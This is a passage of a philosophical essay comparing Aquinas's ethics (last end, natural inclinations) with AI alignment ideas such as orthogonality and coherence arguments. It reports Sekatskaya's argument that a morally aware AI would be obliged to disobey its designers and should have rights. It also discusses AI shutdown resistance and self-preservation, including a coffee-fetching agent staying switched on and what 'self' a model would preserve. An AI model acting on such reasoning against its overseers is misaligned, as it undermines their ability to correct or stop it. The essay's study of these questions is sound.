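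The thesis does not directly contradict Aquinas, who is describing what must happen in a mind before it wills something. Bostrom's planner might not have a will in that sense. Bostrom discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a future Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit considers this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but points out that the man could still be brilliant at planning.

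Bostrom makes the same point about morality. His thesis fits David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate action, but he says it does not depend on that view. Even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully understands them is moved to act on them, an agent might plan superbly but lack the faculty needed to understand them. It might also have a standing desire strong enough to override any motive that came from its beliefs. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a blog post about his later work, notes that his replies to critics rely heavily on the possibility of final goals that are stable and overwhelming in this way.

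### Whether a real intellect would be indifferent to the good

Many followers of Aquinas would refuse to call the paperclip agent intelligent. In *Mind-like Machinery and Godlike Mind*, Gonçalo Costa, writing as The Respectable Thomist, gives a short version of the argument. The intellect guides the will, which necessarily wants the supreme good and wants other things as the intellect judges them to be good. An intellect can also grasp objective moral truths, including that exterminating the human race is intrinsically evil. A machine with an intellect superior to ours would see this more clearly than we do and would not exterminate us.

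Costa thinks that films about murderous machines rely on voluntarism, which he describes as putting the will first and reducing reason to calculating how to get what the will has already chosen. This view of reason is close to "intelligence" in the orthogonality thesis. However, Bostrom uses the word to predict what a system could do and does not claim that human reason is only this kind of calculation.

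Costa's argument assumes that when an intellect sees a moral truth, the will follows. He makes an exception for people dominated by their passions, but a machine might not have passions. Angels are a harder case for the argument, because Aquinas believed that some of them sinned even though they have better intellects than human beings and no bodily passions. He also says in *Of Goodness In General* that a man is called good for his good will and not for his good understanding. A superior intellect would therefore make the extermination of humanity less likely, perhaps much less likely, without ruling it out.

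The argument is also little reassurance about machines that people might actually build. Costa holds that real artificial intelligence is impossible because matter can never acquire an intellectual soul. He supposes it exists only for the sake of argument, and concludes that it would not wipe us out. Neither claim covers a machine that has no intellect but is very good at getting results. Bostrom allows for such a machine, a powerful "optimization process" with nothing that clearly corresponds to human beliefs and desires.

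This reply assumes that superhuman planning can exist without an intellect in Aquinas's sense, which a Thomist could doubt. To plan successfully among human beings, an agent would have to use ideas such as debt, promise and illness, and it may be hard to use them well without understanding them. But the agent could understand what people mean by "wrong", and use that knowledge to predict when they will try to stop it, without treating wrongness as a reason to stop.

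### Natural alignment

Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, starts from premises that Costa would reject but reaches a partly similar conclusion. She is a functionalist, so she defines mental states by the causal roles they play, whatever they are made of. A future AI could therefore be a genuine agent and respond to reasons. She uses "natural alignment" to describe what happens when such an AI keeps or develops values that agree with human morality without being forced to.

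One route to natural alignment depends on moral realism, the view that objective moral truths exist and people can discover them. Moral truths might be like theorems, in that a human, an AI and an extraterrestrial who each prove a theorem correctly arrive at the same result. Sekatskaya sees only "a decent chance" that humans and AI would agree, because what the moral truths are and how anyone discovers them are still open questions.

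She also distinguishes recognising an obligation from being compelled to fulfil it, since free agents can break moral rules. But she then says that, if AIs are agents and moral truth is objective, an AI would depart from human values only where the human list of values was wrong. This doesn't follow, because a free AI could know the right list and still act badly, as people do. She needs a premise that connects recognition with motivation. Aquinas supplies part of one. He holds that what someone understands as good can attract the will, but that the person is still free to prefer some other good.

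Her conditions for agency do not fill the gap either. One of them is "weak reasons-responsiveness", the ability to recognise a sufficient reason to act differently and to act on it in at least some alternative situation. A paperclip agent that would tear up the railway except when a crowded train was approaching would meet this condition.

Under natural alignment, a designer would not control the AI's objective. Sekatskaya says that if the AI discovered that its instructions contradicted the moral truth, it would be morally obliged to disobey them. She expects one conflict to be over the AI's own status, because an AI that understood itself as a moral agent would reject values that treated it as a mere tool. She therefore holds that natural alignment requires legal rights for AI.

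Sekatskaya's other argument does not rely on moral realism. Any social species is likely to adopt a rule against killing members of its own group, because groups without one tend to die out. AI systems could absorb such norms from human writing or adopt them because cooperation benefits them. But an AI that can rewrite itself could delete these norms. Sekatskaya answers with an imaginary "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop people caring about babies. People who care about babies would refuse to take it, even for a reward, and she argues that an AI that identified with its moral values would likewise refuse to delete them.

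Bostrom had used similar reasoning in 2003 to argue that a superintelligence with a friendly goal would stay friendly, since a true friend does not try to become someone who wants to hurt you. The reasoning works equally well for any other goal, so an agent that wanted only paperclips would refuse a pill that made it care about babies. Sekatskaya thinks that a superintelligence would probably not want paperclips, because it would respond to reasons and would have learned from all of human culture. Her prediction about the systems people will build is compatible with the orthogonality thesis.

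## One last end and one utility function

Bostrom's paperclip agent compares all its plans on one scale, the number of clips. Aquinas also gives each person a single ultimate aim, a last end that they want for itself and for the sake of which they want everything else. Some theorists of AI have similarly argued that any capable agent will act as if it were maximising one utility function. But Aquinas reasons from what desire is, while the theorists reason from what consistent choices look like. The similarity therefore doesn't justify treating a machine's utility function as its last end, or citing Aquinas as evidence that a well-made agent needs a single utility function.

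### Why a chain of ends has to stop

A man buys flour to bake bread, and bakes bread to feed his children. In article 4 of *Man's Ultimate End*, Aquinas argues that a chain like this must have a starting point in two respects. In the order of intention, it starts from the last end. The man wants flour only because he wants bread, and bread only because he wants his children fed, so if he wanted nothing for its own sake, he would want nothing at all. In the order of execution, the chain starts from the first step, such as walking to the shop. If every step required an earlier one, he would deliberate forever and never act.

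The argument applies only when the man wants each thing in the series for the sake of the next. Aquinas allows endless series whose members are connected only incidentally. For example, a person can want something, want to want it, and so on without limit, because all these acts of will concern the same end.

In Article 4, Aquinas asks whether human life has a last end. *Treatise on Beatitude*, a set of study notes on this part of the *Summa*, observes that his argument seems to show only that each human act has one. The man might bake for his children's sake and play chess for its own sake, with no further end connecting the two.

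### Why a person has one last end at a time

Aquinas gives three arguments in article 5. The first is that everything seeks its own perfection, so a person wants her last end as her complete good. A complete good would leave her with nothing more to want. If she still needed a second thing, the first would not have been complete, so she can't want two separate things, each as her complete good.

The second argument compares willing to reasoning. Reasoning starts from something people know naturally, so willing must start from something they desire naturally, and Aquinas says that nature tends towards only one thing. The third argument is about how acts are classified. The immediate end of an act determines its species, so killing a man to uphold justice differs in kind from killing him in anger. But all objects of the will belong to one genus, and Aquinas thinks this requires a single last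 end.

The case for a single last end rests mainly on the first argument. The second is hard to reconcile with I-II 94.2, where human nature tends towards life, offspring, truth and society, unless these goods are parts of one perfection. The third may show only that people want everything they want as something good.

One last end can include several things. Augustine reported that some philosophers placed the last end in pleasure, tranquillity, the gifts of nature and virtue. Aquinas replies that they took all four together as one complete good. He also holds that people can change their last end, but can't have two unrelated ones at the same time.

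In article 6 Aquinas argues that people want everything for the sake of their last end, because anything less than the complete good attracts them as a step towards it. Games and pure science seem to be exceptions, since people pursue them for their own sake. Aquinas answers that the pleasure or rest a player gets from a game is part of her complete good. She doesn't have to think about her last end while she plays. A traveller doesn't have to think about his destination at every step either, but his original intention to get there still explains why he is walking.

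In Article 7, Aquinas asks whether everyone has the same last end. He answers that they do in concept, because everyone wants to be fulfilled, but that they disagree about what would fulfil them. Some choose riches and others choose pleasure. He compares this to the way everyone enjoys sweetness, but some prefer wine and others honey. He adds that the most pleasant sweet thing is the one that a person with the best taste enjoys most, and likewise the most complete good is the one that a person with well-disposed affections wants.

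In Article 8, Aquinas distinguishes the thing a person wants from her possession of it. A miser's end can mean either the money or having it. In the first sense, God is the last end of all creatures, but only rational creatures can attain God by knowing and loving him. In the next two questions, Aquinas argues that no created good could satisfy the will completely, and that perfect happiness consists in seeing God's essence, which is not possible in this life.

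*Treatise on Beatitude* argues that, for Aquinas, being fulfilled involves loving God more than oneself and one's neighbour as oneself, so an ethics that starts from each person's own fulfilment need not be selfish.

### The charge of a fallacy

*Macdonald, Scott* (2010), a blog summary of a 1991 paper by the philosopher Scott MacDonald, describes two objections that Elizabeth Anscombe raised to this way of thinking. One was that some human actions may have no particular end. Aquinas can partly answer this, since he doesn't count thoughtless movements as human actions and can say that someone who hums for no reason finds it pleasant.

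Her other objection was that "every chain of ends stops at some end" does not imply "there is some end at which every chain stops." In the same way, every child has a mother, but no woman is the mother of every child.

MacDonald defended Aquinas against her. *Practical Reasoning, Human Goods and the End of Man* defends Aristotle, from whom Aquinas took the idea of a last end. On its reading, Aristotle first says only that each chain of choices has its own end, which might be honour for one chain and pleasure for another. The claim that all acts have the same end is a separate step.

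Aquinas separates the steps more clearly. In article 4 he argues that chains of ends stop, and in article 5 he gives new reasons for thinking that a person has only one last end. He therefore avoids the fallacy of inferring a single last end from the fact that every chain stops, though anyone who relied on article 4 alone would commit it. His conclusion depends mainly on the premise that a last end must satisfy every desire.

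### Grisez's case for several last ends

Grisez attacked this premise in 2001 with four examples of people who seem to have more than one last end:

- A devout eleven-year-old hopes for heaven and plays baseball just for fun. He has never connected the two.
- A politician lives for power and for sexual pleasure. He gives up the pleasure only when a scandal threatens his career.
- A religious woman decides to live with a man who is not free to marry her. In the same decision she resolves to keep her faith and hope for eventual repentance.
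- A faithful Christian deliberately commits a venial sin, a minor sin that does not destroy her love of God.

MacDonald (2001), in *Aquinas's Ultimate Ends*, replied that the examples miss the point. On his reading, the single last end is something general, such as happiness or a life complete in goodness, and people can want happiness while pursuing several concrete things.

In *The True Ultimate End of Human Beings*, Grisez (2008) replied with Aquinas's own examples. Article 5 mentions gluttons, whose last end is the pleasures of the belly, and the philosophers who combined four goods. These are definite goods, so Grisez concluded that the article must mean a person can have only one concrete last end, even if that end is a set. The examples support Grisez's reading of Aquinas, but MacDonald's version is easier to defend because it requires much less to be true about what people want.

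Another critic, W. H. Marshner, distinguished the package of goods that a person regards as complete from the arrangement by which she hopes to get it, such as becoming rich. He thought Aquinas limited people to one package but let them have more than one arrangement. Grisez replied that Aquinas draws no such distinction. A miser intends both money and its possession in a single act of will, so these can't be two last ends.

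Grisez conceded that Aquinas could account for three of his four examples. The boy's last end could be a set including God and baseball, since the boy blamelessly supposes that God alone would not satisfy him. The politician's could be power and pleasure together, and the religious woman's could be God and the relationship.

This answer doesn't work for the venial sinner, because Aquinas says her last end is still God alone. Grisez imagines Miriam, who became a wife and mother for the sake of God's kingdom. When she buys groceries she is thinking about dinner, but the kingdom is her ultimate reason for the trip. She then lies to her mother to conceal something her sister has told her. Aquinas would say that she still refers what she loves to God "habitually", without thinking of him. Grisez objects that a habitual end has to be her real reason for acting, and that God's goodness can't be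 a reason to sin. Since Aquinas also holds that nobody acts without a last end, Miriam must have a second one when she lies.

Di Blasi (2001) argued in *Ultimate End, Human Freedom, and Beatitude* that people who sin venially never stop regarding God as their last end, but pursue their happiness in a disordered way. Grisez agrees that God remains a last end for them but denies that God is their only last end, and he says that Di Blasi assumed the point in dispute.

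The argument creates a real problem for Aquinas, but it relies on his account of sin. Grisez objects more generally that human fulfilment can never be complete. Everyone has more desires than they can satisfy and has to give up some goods to pursue others. Someone who marries, for example, gives up the goods of a single life. Grisez also finds a tension in Aquinas's account of heaven. If seeing God left people with nothing else to want, they would have no reason to talk to each other, yet Aquinas says that friends add to their well-being. Grisez proposes that the true last end is God's kingdom, a community in which people enjoy all the human goods and their fulfilment increases for ever.

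### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The argument for a single utility function does not mention fulfilment. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern studied preferences between lotteries, meaning lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Their theorem uses four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
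- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it would give up B for a gamble between A and C if the chance of A were high enough, and would keep B if that chance were low enough.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and some third thing to a gamble at the same odds between B and that third thing.

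An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function *u* represents them. This means that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

*EU* = *p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*x*₂) + … + *p*ₙ*u*(*x*ₙ)

Suppose a woman prefers a holiday by the sea to one in the mountains, and prefers either to staying at home. We can assign the sea a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between being sure of the mountains and a gamble with a 70% chance of the sea and a 30% chance of home, the mountains have a utility of 0.7. A 50% chance of the mountains, otherwise home, then has an expected utility of 0.35, and a 40% chance of the sea, otherwise home, has an expected utility of 0.4. If she satisfies the axioms, she will choose the 40% chance of the sea.

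The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Any other scale would work if it kept the ratios between the gaps, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do for temperature. The theorem implies only that the woman's preferences match those of someone who maximises expected utility. She doesn't need to calculate utilities or have any such numbers in her head.

### Money pumps and the coherence argument

An agent that violates transitivity can lose money without getting anything for it. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, strongly enough to pay 1 unit for each swap. It begins with C and 100 units, and a trader offers it the following swaps:

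| Swap | What the agent gives | What it has afterwards | Units left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C and 1 unit | B | 99 |
| 2 | B and 1 unit | A | 98 |
| 3 | A and 1 unit | C | 97 |

After three swaps the agent has C again, but it is 3 units poorer. After 33 such rounds it has C and 1 unit left, which it pays for B. It has then spent all 100 units to get B, which it could have bought at the start for 1.

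Philosophers call this a money pump. Coherence arguments use such cases to predict how AI systems will behave. In outline, an agent that violates the axioms will sometimes accept needless losses. A highly capable agent won't, so it will satisfy the axioms and, by the theorem, act as if it maximised expected utility. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities" is a well-known defence, included in *Coherence Arguments*, a list of posts on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI.

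The same list includes the philosopher Elliott Thornley's reply, "There are no coherence theorems". He means that no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility or else accept needless losses. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about losses. The related complete class theorem concerns policies that do worse than an alternative in some circumstances and better in none, but it already assumes completeness and transitivity. Only money-pump arguments could connect the axioms to losses, and those arguments rest on further assumptions about how agents choose.

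Thornley concentrates on completeness because the most careful money-pump arguments for the other axioms assume it. Suppose a woman has job offers in Lisbon and Oslo and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, an extra €10 from the Lisbon employer would make her prefer that job. If it wouldn't, she has a gap in her preferences and violates completeness.

A trader might try to exploit the gap by offering her two swaps. She starts with the Lisbon job plus €10 and swaps it for Oslo, since she does not prefer Lisbon. She then swaps Oslo for the Lisbon job without the €10, and ends up with something worse than she started with. She can avoid this by never accepting anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. After choosing Oslo, she would refuse the Lisbon job without the €10. The rule doesn't require her to act against any preference, because she never preferred Lisbon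 to Oslo.

Defenders of coherence arguments reply that once she has chosen Oslo, an observer would think she valued it at least as highly as Lisbon plus €10. Her memory of the choice seems to complete her preferences. This is a reasonable description of her later choices, but it depends on which job she happened to choose first. If she had kept the Lisbon offer, the same observer would have assigned her different utilities. Incomplete preferences also matter for AI safety, since Thornley hopes to use them to design agents that accept being shut down.

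Some defenders also consider the dispute partly verbal, because there are real theorems linking consistent behaviour to utility functions. John Wentworth and David Lorell later presented one in a post called "A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem". Thornley can accept that such theorems exist, but he objects that they don't support the prediction about capable AI.

### Whether capable agents would avoid exploitation

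The other axioms are open to doubt too. The closest thing to a money pump for continuity involves an agent that would pay a penny to remove any risk, however small, of some terrible outcome. This may be unwise, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, and an agent that considered the outcome infinitely bad might think the protection worth a penny. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, notes that philosophers have challenged independence and transitivity even as requirements on rational choice.

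The prediction also assumes that capable agents will avoid being exploitable. But a flaw in an agent's preferences does no harm unless somebody knows about it, wants to exploit it and can offer the right trades. Company boards face strong competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. If three directors rank plans X, Y and Z in the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Most real exploitation relies on lies, threats or better information, and consistent preferences give little protection against these. Checking a vast range of preferences for consistency also takes computing power that a developer could use to make the system better at its task.

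A weaker version of the coherence argument holds despite these objections. Developers will probably train a system out of any inconsistency that regularly leaves it worse off. The system's choices would then be roughly consistent in common situations, but they wouldn't obey the axioms everywhere.

Even perfect consistency would reveal little about a system's goals. The agent in the money pump looks irrational if A, B and C have fixed values, but it may want B at the first step, A at the second and C at the third, in which case each payment gets it what it wants. A detailed enough utility function can fit any behaviour in this way. To predict a system's behaviour, a theorist has to know something about its utility function in advance, for example that it depends on the number of paperclips and not on the order of trades.

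Thorstad adds that an agent may have a rich set of final goals, so anyone predicting its behaviour must also specify how it balances them. A means that serves one goal may conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. He also cites Bales (2025), who challenges the assumption that AI agents maximise goals at all.

### Comparing the last end with a utility function

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require an agent's preferences to be consistent but don't restrict what the agent wants, so a miser, a nurse and a paperclip agent could all satisfy them. For Aquinas, the last end is a person's real fulfilment, so a miser with consistent preferences is still mistaken. Conversely, a woman devoted to God might have cyclic preferences among three kinds of soup, which would violate transitivity without changing her last end.

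A last end also explains a person's actions, whereas a utility function may only summarise her choices. Miriam goes to the shop because of her vocation, and would not go if she had no ends. An engineer could build a machine that calculated utilities and acted on the result, but the theorem doesn't imply that a consistent machine works this way. Fitting a utility function to a language model's choices therefore doesn't show that the model wants anything for its own sake.

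A person who has attained her last end, as Aquinas describes it, can rest in it and has nothing left to secure. The paperclip agent never reaches that point, because another clip always adds to its utility. Some utility functions do have a maximum. For example, a machine that scores 1 if it delivers a cup of coffee and 0 otherwise can't score more than 1. But if it maximises expected utility, it still has a reason to raise its confidence of success from 99% to 99.9%, and may try to stay switched on to keep checking.

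Aquinas thinks only God can bring this rest, and only after death. If a designer removed God from the structure and kept the created goods, the machine would have no complete good to rest in. Grisez's version has no stopping point either, since he expects fulfilment to grow for ever, though by this he means that people would share more fully in friendship, knowledge and other goods, not that a single total would rise.

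Aquinas's last end can be a set of goods, and a utility function can likewise give value to several, such as health, privacy and education. But a utility function also fixes how much of each good is worth giving up for another. A hospital AI system's utility function, for example, would determine how large a risk to a patient's health would justify revealing her medical history. A last end made up of health and privacy doesn't imply any such rate of exchange, and if basic goods are incommensurable, as Grisez holds, there may be no correct rate.

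The two theories have a similar weakness. MacDonald can reconcile almost any life with a single last end by calling that end "happiness", and a theorist can reconcile almost any behaviour with a utility function by describing the outcomes in enough detail. In both cases, the claim that the agent's goals are unified becomes easier to defend as it becomes less useful for predicting what the agent will pursue.

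Neither theory supports the other. Someone who satisfied all four axioms would have a consistent ranking, but it would not show which things she wanted for their own sake and which only as means, so it could not show that she had a last end. Aquinas's arguments don't establish the axioms, because a person can want everything for the sake of happiness and still have no preference between Lisbon and Oslo, with or without the extra €10.

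Article 4 doesn't rule out the money pump. Aquinas forbids an endless chain in which an agent wants each thing only for the sake of the next. The agent in the pump wants B for its own sake when it gives up C, and then wants A in the same way when it gives up B. Each swap has its own end, so the series is incidental, and Aquinas allows incidental series to continue indefinitely. He could still criticise the agent for wasting money that would have served its last end, but only if he knew what that end was.

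## How inclinations become precepts, and in what order

Neither the last end nor the first principle specifies which particular goods a person should pursue. In I-II 94.2, Aquinas identifies these goods by moving from a tendency in human nature to a judgement that its object is good, and from there to a precept.

### Why not every urge counts

Matchulat (2021) argues in *Thomas Aquinas on Natural Inclinations* that natural appetite is a better guide to the good than appetites that follow perception or thought. His example is a dog that smells chocolate and wants to eat it, although chocolate is bad for dogs. That desire comes only from the smell, whereas the dog's inclination to nourish itself comes from its being a dog and aims at something really good for it.

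A person can have a natural inclination without feeling it. A patient who has lost her appetite is still inclined to nourish herself, because she is still human. Common behavior is not necessarily a natural inclination either. Levering (2006), in *Natural Law and Natural Inclinations*, quotes the philosopher Martin Rhonheimer, who argues that what an animal regularly does is a guide to what is good for it, but that human beings act freely and can regularly choose badly. Even if most people lied every week, that would not show that they have a natural inclination to lie.

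It is harder to explain how people identify the inclinations that do count. According to Matchulat, they observe what a thing does and what its activities are directed to, then infer its powers, inclinations and nature. But people take revenge as well as raise children, so an observer needs some idea of what completes a human being before deciding which of these activities reveals a natural inclination.

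Aquinas thinks natural inclinations are guaranteed to aim at real goods because God gave each nature its inclinations. Matchulat argues that evolution doesn't threaten this guarantee, because God could have produced dogs and people through evolution. He also thinks that if evolution had worked without God, the inclinations would be unreliable guides to what is good. That seems too strong, since natural selection would probably still produce animals that tend to eat what nourishes them. But selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, which may include hostility to strangers. Someone who uses Aquinas's list of inclinations without assuming that God gave them therefore needs another way to tell natural inclinations from other inherited tendencies.

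The list of inclinations in I-II 94.2 is probably not complete. Matchulat finds that Aquinas also mentions natural inclinations to virtue, to setting aside time for sleep and meals, and to knowing the future by human means.

### From the inclination to a duty

Turning the inclination to raise children into a duty takes a lot of reasoning. Reason grasps raising children as good, but this good includes more for human beings than for the other animals that share the inclination. Villanueva, in *Against the Modern Culture of Artificial Subtraction*, describes it as bringing up persons capable of reason, virtue, friendship and worship. A child who was well fed but never taught to speak would have received only part of this good.

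The precept is that people should raise and educate their children. Aquinas does not conclude that everyone must have children. He says elsewhere that each person has to eat, but that it is enough for the human race if some people have children. He derives parents' further duties from facts about the young. In the *Summa contra Gentiles*, he observes that male dogs leave after mating because the female can rear the puppies alone, whereas some birds stay together until their chicks can feed themselves. Human children need many years of care and instruction, so he argues that their parents should stay together too.

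If a country's law requires children to start school at six, a father there has a duty to enrol his six-year-old daughter. Nobody could deduce that age from human nature, and the legislature might reasonably have chosen seven. Aquinas calls this way of making a general precept specific a "determination". Villanueva gives the example of traffic, where natural law requires public safety but doesn't specify which side of the road people should drive on. Once the authorities have chosen a side, drivers have a duty to keep to it.

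A specific duty can also have exceptions. Aquinas's example is the duty to return goods held for someone else, which does not apply if the owner wants to use them to attack his own country. Villanueva takes a modern version from the philosopher J. Budziszewski, in which a drunk man asks for his car keys. Likewise, the father would be right to keep his daughter at home if the school building were about to collapse. In each case the exception depends on the rule's purpose, so inconvenience alone does not justify ignoring the rule.

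### What reason adds to an inclination

Servais Pinckaers, a Belgian Dominican theologian, held that reason recognises an order the inclinations already have. He argued that natural inclinations make freedom possible, because a person attracted to nothing would have no reason to choose anything. He blamed the fourteenth-century philosopher William of Ockham for the opposite idea, that people show their freedom best by resisting their inclinations. Pinckaers also denied that people have a merely animal layer that reason must civilise. Even the inclination to stay alive, he thought, has a human meaning from the start, since someone who loves her own life can understand what life is worth to her neighbour.

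Rhonheimer thinks that reason makes the inclinations normative. By itself, the sexual inclination is an attraction between bodies. When reason grasps it as a human good, it becomes faithful love between two people who share the task of raising children. Reason also changes the inclination to self-preservation, so that a person may give up his life for someone else. Rhonheimer compares inclination to matter and reason to form, like the bronze of a statue and its shape. He holds that human reason shares in God's reason, and that it discovers the good rather than inventing it, in a being whose nature is partly made up of the inclinations.

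Levering sides with Pinckaers, objecting that practical reason could not direct anyone to a particular end without some earlier understanding of how human ends are ordered. If sexual attraction had no direction of its own, it is hard to see why reason should direct it to marriage and children rather than to something else. A later article, *Aquinas on Natural Law, Natural Inclinations, and Absolute Moral Norms* (2025), likewise denies that the body is merely a biological base for the rational person, but adds that people come to know the human good while seeking particular goods. This leaves more room for the practical experience that Rhonheimer emphasises.

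Both sides can cite I-II 94.2. Aquinas says there that the inclinations belong to natural law insofar as reason rules them, which favours Rhonheimer. He also says that the precepts follow the order of the inclinations, which favours Pinckaers and Levering.

The two sides would agree about most actual conduct. In Codognato's (2024) *Human Flourishing, Human Nature, and Practices*, a woman who eats ice cream with every meal acts on the inclination to feed herself, but in a way that damages her health. A cannibal preserves his own life by denying the same good to the person he eats. The inclination supplies the end, nourishment, while reason has to work out what to eat, how much, and whether doing so harms anyone else. Pinckaers and Rhonheimer could both accept this, but they disagree about whether the standard that reason applies was already in the inclination. On Pinckaers's view, a complete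 description of human inclinations would give a designer norms to read correctly, whereas on Rhonheimer's it would contain no norms until someone had made practical judgements about it.

### How people recognise the goods

Matchulat asks how an ordinary person comes to see these things as good. He rejects two readings of Aquinas. On the first, people study human nature, discover its inclinations and conclude that the objects of those inclinations are good. On the second, they look inside themselves, notice their deepest inclinations and draw the same conclusion. Matchulat objects that Aquinas thought everyone knew the basic goods, including medieval peasants who had no concept of a natural inclination. Aquinas also says that reason "naturally" grasps the goods, which suggests that people don't infer them from something else.

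On Matchulat's own reading, the inclinations direct a person's attention to things that would fulfil her and make those things look attractive, usually without her noticing. For example, a mother in a noisy room hears her baby crying and sees that he needs feeding, without reasoning from a premise about mammals. From many experiences of this kind, her intellect forms the general judgement that looking after children is good.

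Matchulat supports this with Aristotle's saying that how an end appears to a person depends on what the person is like. Aquinas applies it to the natural desires to exist, to live and to understand. He also says that a chaste person can judge correctly about chastity because she is inclined to it, while someone without the virtue could reach the same judgement by studying ethics. Matchulat thinks natural inclinations give everyone a similar kind of knowledge about the basic goods.

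Matchulat admits that Aquinas says little about the psychology, so the mechanism of attention is a reconstruction. It also has to avoid the circularity that Van Dyke, in *A Thomistic Account of Natural Understanding of the Human Good*, criticises in John Bowlin's interpretation. Bowlin holds that the intellect sees things as good because the will is already disposed towards them. Van Dyke replies that the will can't move the intellect until the intellect has presented it with some good. Matchulat can answer that inclinations affect where the intellect looks, not what it finds there. But he also says that they make things look attractive, which does seem to affect what it finds. A gambler's inclination also draws his attention to betting shops and makes them look attractive. Attention is a guide to real goods only if the inclination behind it is natural and reliable, so Matchulat's account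 still depends on the guarantee that Aquinas gets from God.

Matchulat takes a position between McInerny's and that of Grisez and Finnis on whether "ought" can be derived from "is". Matchulat holds that ordinary people grasp the goods directly, but that a philosopher can also derive them. Aquinas himself uses the inclination to self-preservation to argue that suicide is wrong. Van Dyke objects to Finnis that, if practical insight does not depend at all on theoretical knowledge, it is unclear where people get their idea of the good.

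### Three meanings of "order"

Aquinas says that the precepts follow the order of the inclinations, but he doesn't explain what kind of order he means. The sequence probably comes from Cicero's *De officiis* ("On Duties", 44 BC). In book I, Cicero begins with the instinct of every living creature to preserve itself, then discusses mating and the care of the young, and then turns to human beings, whose reason leads them to form societies and search for truth. Aquinas does not cite him in I-II 94.2, but the resemblance is close, and Pinckaers called Cicero's text the best possible introduction to Aquinas on the inclinations. Aquinas extended the first level from living creatures to all substances and specified that the truth people seek is above all the truth about God.

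The order may run from general to specific, narrowing from substances to animals to rational animals. In an essay in the Pontifical Academy of St. Thomas Aquinas' *The Human Animal* (2011), the Jesuit philosopher Kevin Flannery finds this pattern. It fits the wording of Aquinas's article best, because he introduces the first two levels by naming the other things that share the inclination, and the third by what is special to human beings. But classifying the inclinations this way doesn't establish which should take priority.

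Others rank the inclinations by dignity, with the rational level highest. Levering calls the inclinations a hierarchy, and Villanueva argues that the lower goods fulfil people only when higher goods direct them. Health, for example, should serve love, work and worship, and people who pursue it for its own sake end up measuring their bodies instead of using them. This agrees with Aquinas's view that reason should govern the other inclinations. But reason can govern them without always putting rational goods ahead of bodily ones. It may judge, for instance, that a tired student should stop reading and go to bed.

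A third possibility is an order of urgency, with survival first. Villanueva also supports this when he calls life the foundation of all other human goods, since people must be alive to raise children or learn anything. Flannery says that the desire to survive is at the heart of natural law. He points to Aquinas's reply to an objection about bodily desire, which also mentions the aggressive part of the soul, and he connects this part with fighting and self-defence. This evidence is slight, because people also fight for their children and their beliefs. And although people need life to enjoy any other good, this doesn't show that life should come first when they have to risk it for something else.

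Suppose an accountant discovers that a minister has stolen public money. The minister threatens to have her killed if she tells a newspaper, and she believes him. No court has summoned her. Telling the truth belongs to the third level, because Aquinas thinks people could not live together unless they could believe one another.

If the inclinations are ranked by dignity, she should speak, since truth and society rank above survival. If they are ranked by urgency, she should keep quiet, at least until she is safe. If they are only arranged from general to specific, the order doesn't help her decide, because it only separates the inclination to stay in existence, which she shares with rocks, from the inclination to live in society, which she doesn't.

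Neither dignity nor urgency works as a strict rule for ranking the inclinations. If dignity always came first, someone would have to risk her life to expose a false claim for a taxi fare. If urgency did, she would have to stay silent about the theft of an entire health budget whenever speaking carried a one-in-a-million risk of death. Instead of comparing levels to decide such cases, Aquinas holds that people may prudently withhold the truth but may not lie, even to save someone from danger. That rule depends on a difference between silence and lying that isn't in the list of inclinations.

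Giving an AI adviser the four goods in Aquinas's order would therefore not settle how it should answer the accountant. The designer would still have to decide whether one good always takes priority or how much of one is worth risking for another, and that decision would determine the advice.

Conflicts can also arise within a single level, as when the search for truth takes someone away from people who need him. Later in book I, Cicero imagines a man absorbed in studying the nature of the universe who hears that his country is in danger. Cicero says anyone would drop his studies and go to help, and concludes that duties to society come before the pursuit of knowledge. He needed this separate argument because his list of inclinations had not settled which comes first.

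## Which human inclinations a machine could share

An AI adviser could list all four of Aquinas's goods without being inclined to any of them. A machine has an inclination in his sense only if it has a nature, its tendency comes from that nature, and what it tends towards is good for it.

For Thomists, a thing can have an inclination without having feelings. Aquinas attributes one to a falling stone. In *Virtuous AI?*, Tabaczek allows that "appetite" could apply to lifeless objects, including AI systems, if it means only an inclination to what accords with a thing's nature.

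### Staying in being

Aquinas holds that every substance is inclined to preserve its own being. A thing therefore needs neither life nor knowledge to have this inclination, but it must be a single thing with a being to preserve.

Tabaczek doubts that an AI system is a substance, describing such systems as "sophisticated aggregates of parts" with only an accidental unity, roughly the unity of things that someone has put together. A dog's heart is a working heart only as part of a dog, but a chip taken out of one server works just as well in another. On this view, the silicon has the first inclination, which is to preserve its own being, and the AI system is an arrangement of things that have it.

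However, developers who talk about a model usually mean its weights, not the hardware. Suppose a company stores a model's weights on a hundred servers, each running fifty conversations at once. The "self" for the model to preserve could be any of these:

- The weights as a pattern of numbers. Like the text of a novel, the pattern survives as long as one copy does, so the company could wipe 99 servers without destroying it.
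- One stored copy of the weights. This is a physical thing in a definite place, but it does nothing until a server runs it.
- A running instance, meaning the process that handles one conversation or task. It usually ends when the conversation or task does.
- The model's character, meaning its learned dispositions. Further training can change these while every server stays on, and a model with different weights might have much the same ones.

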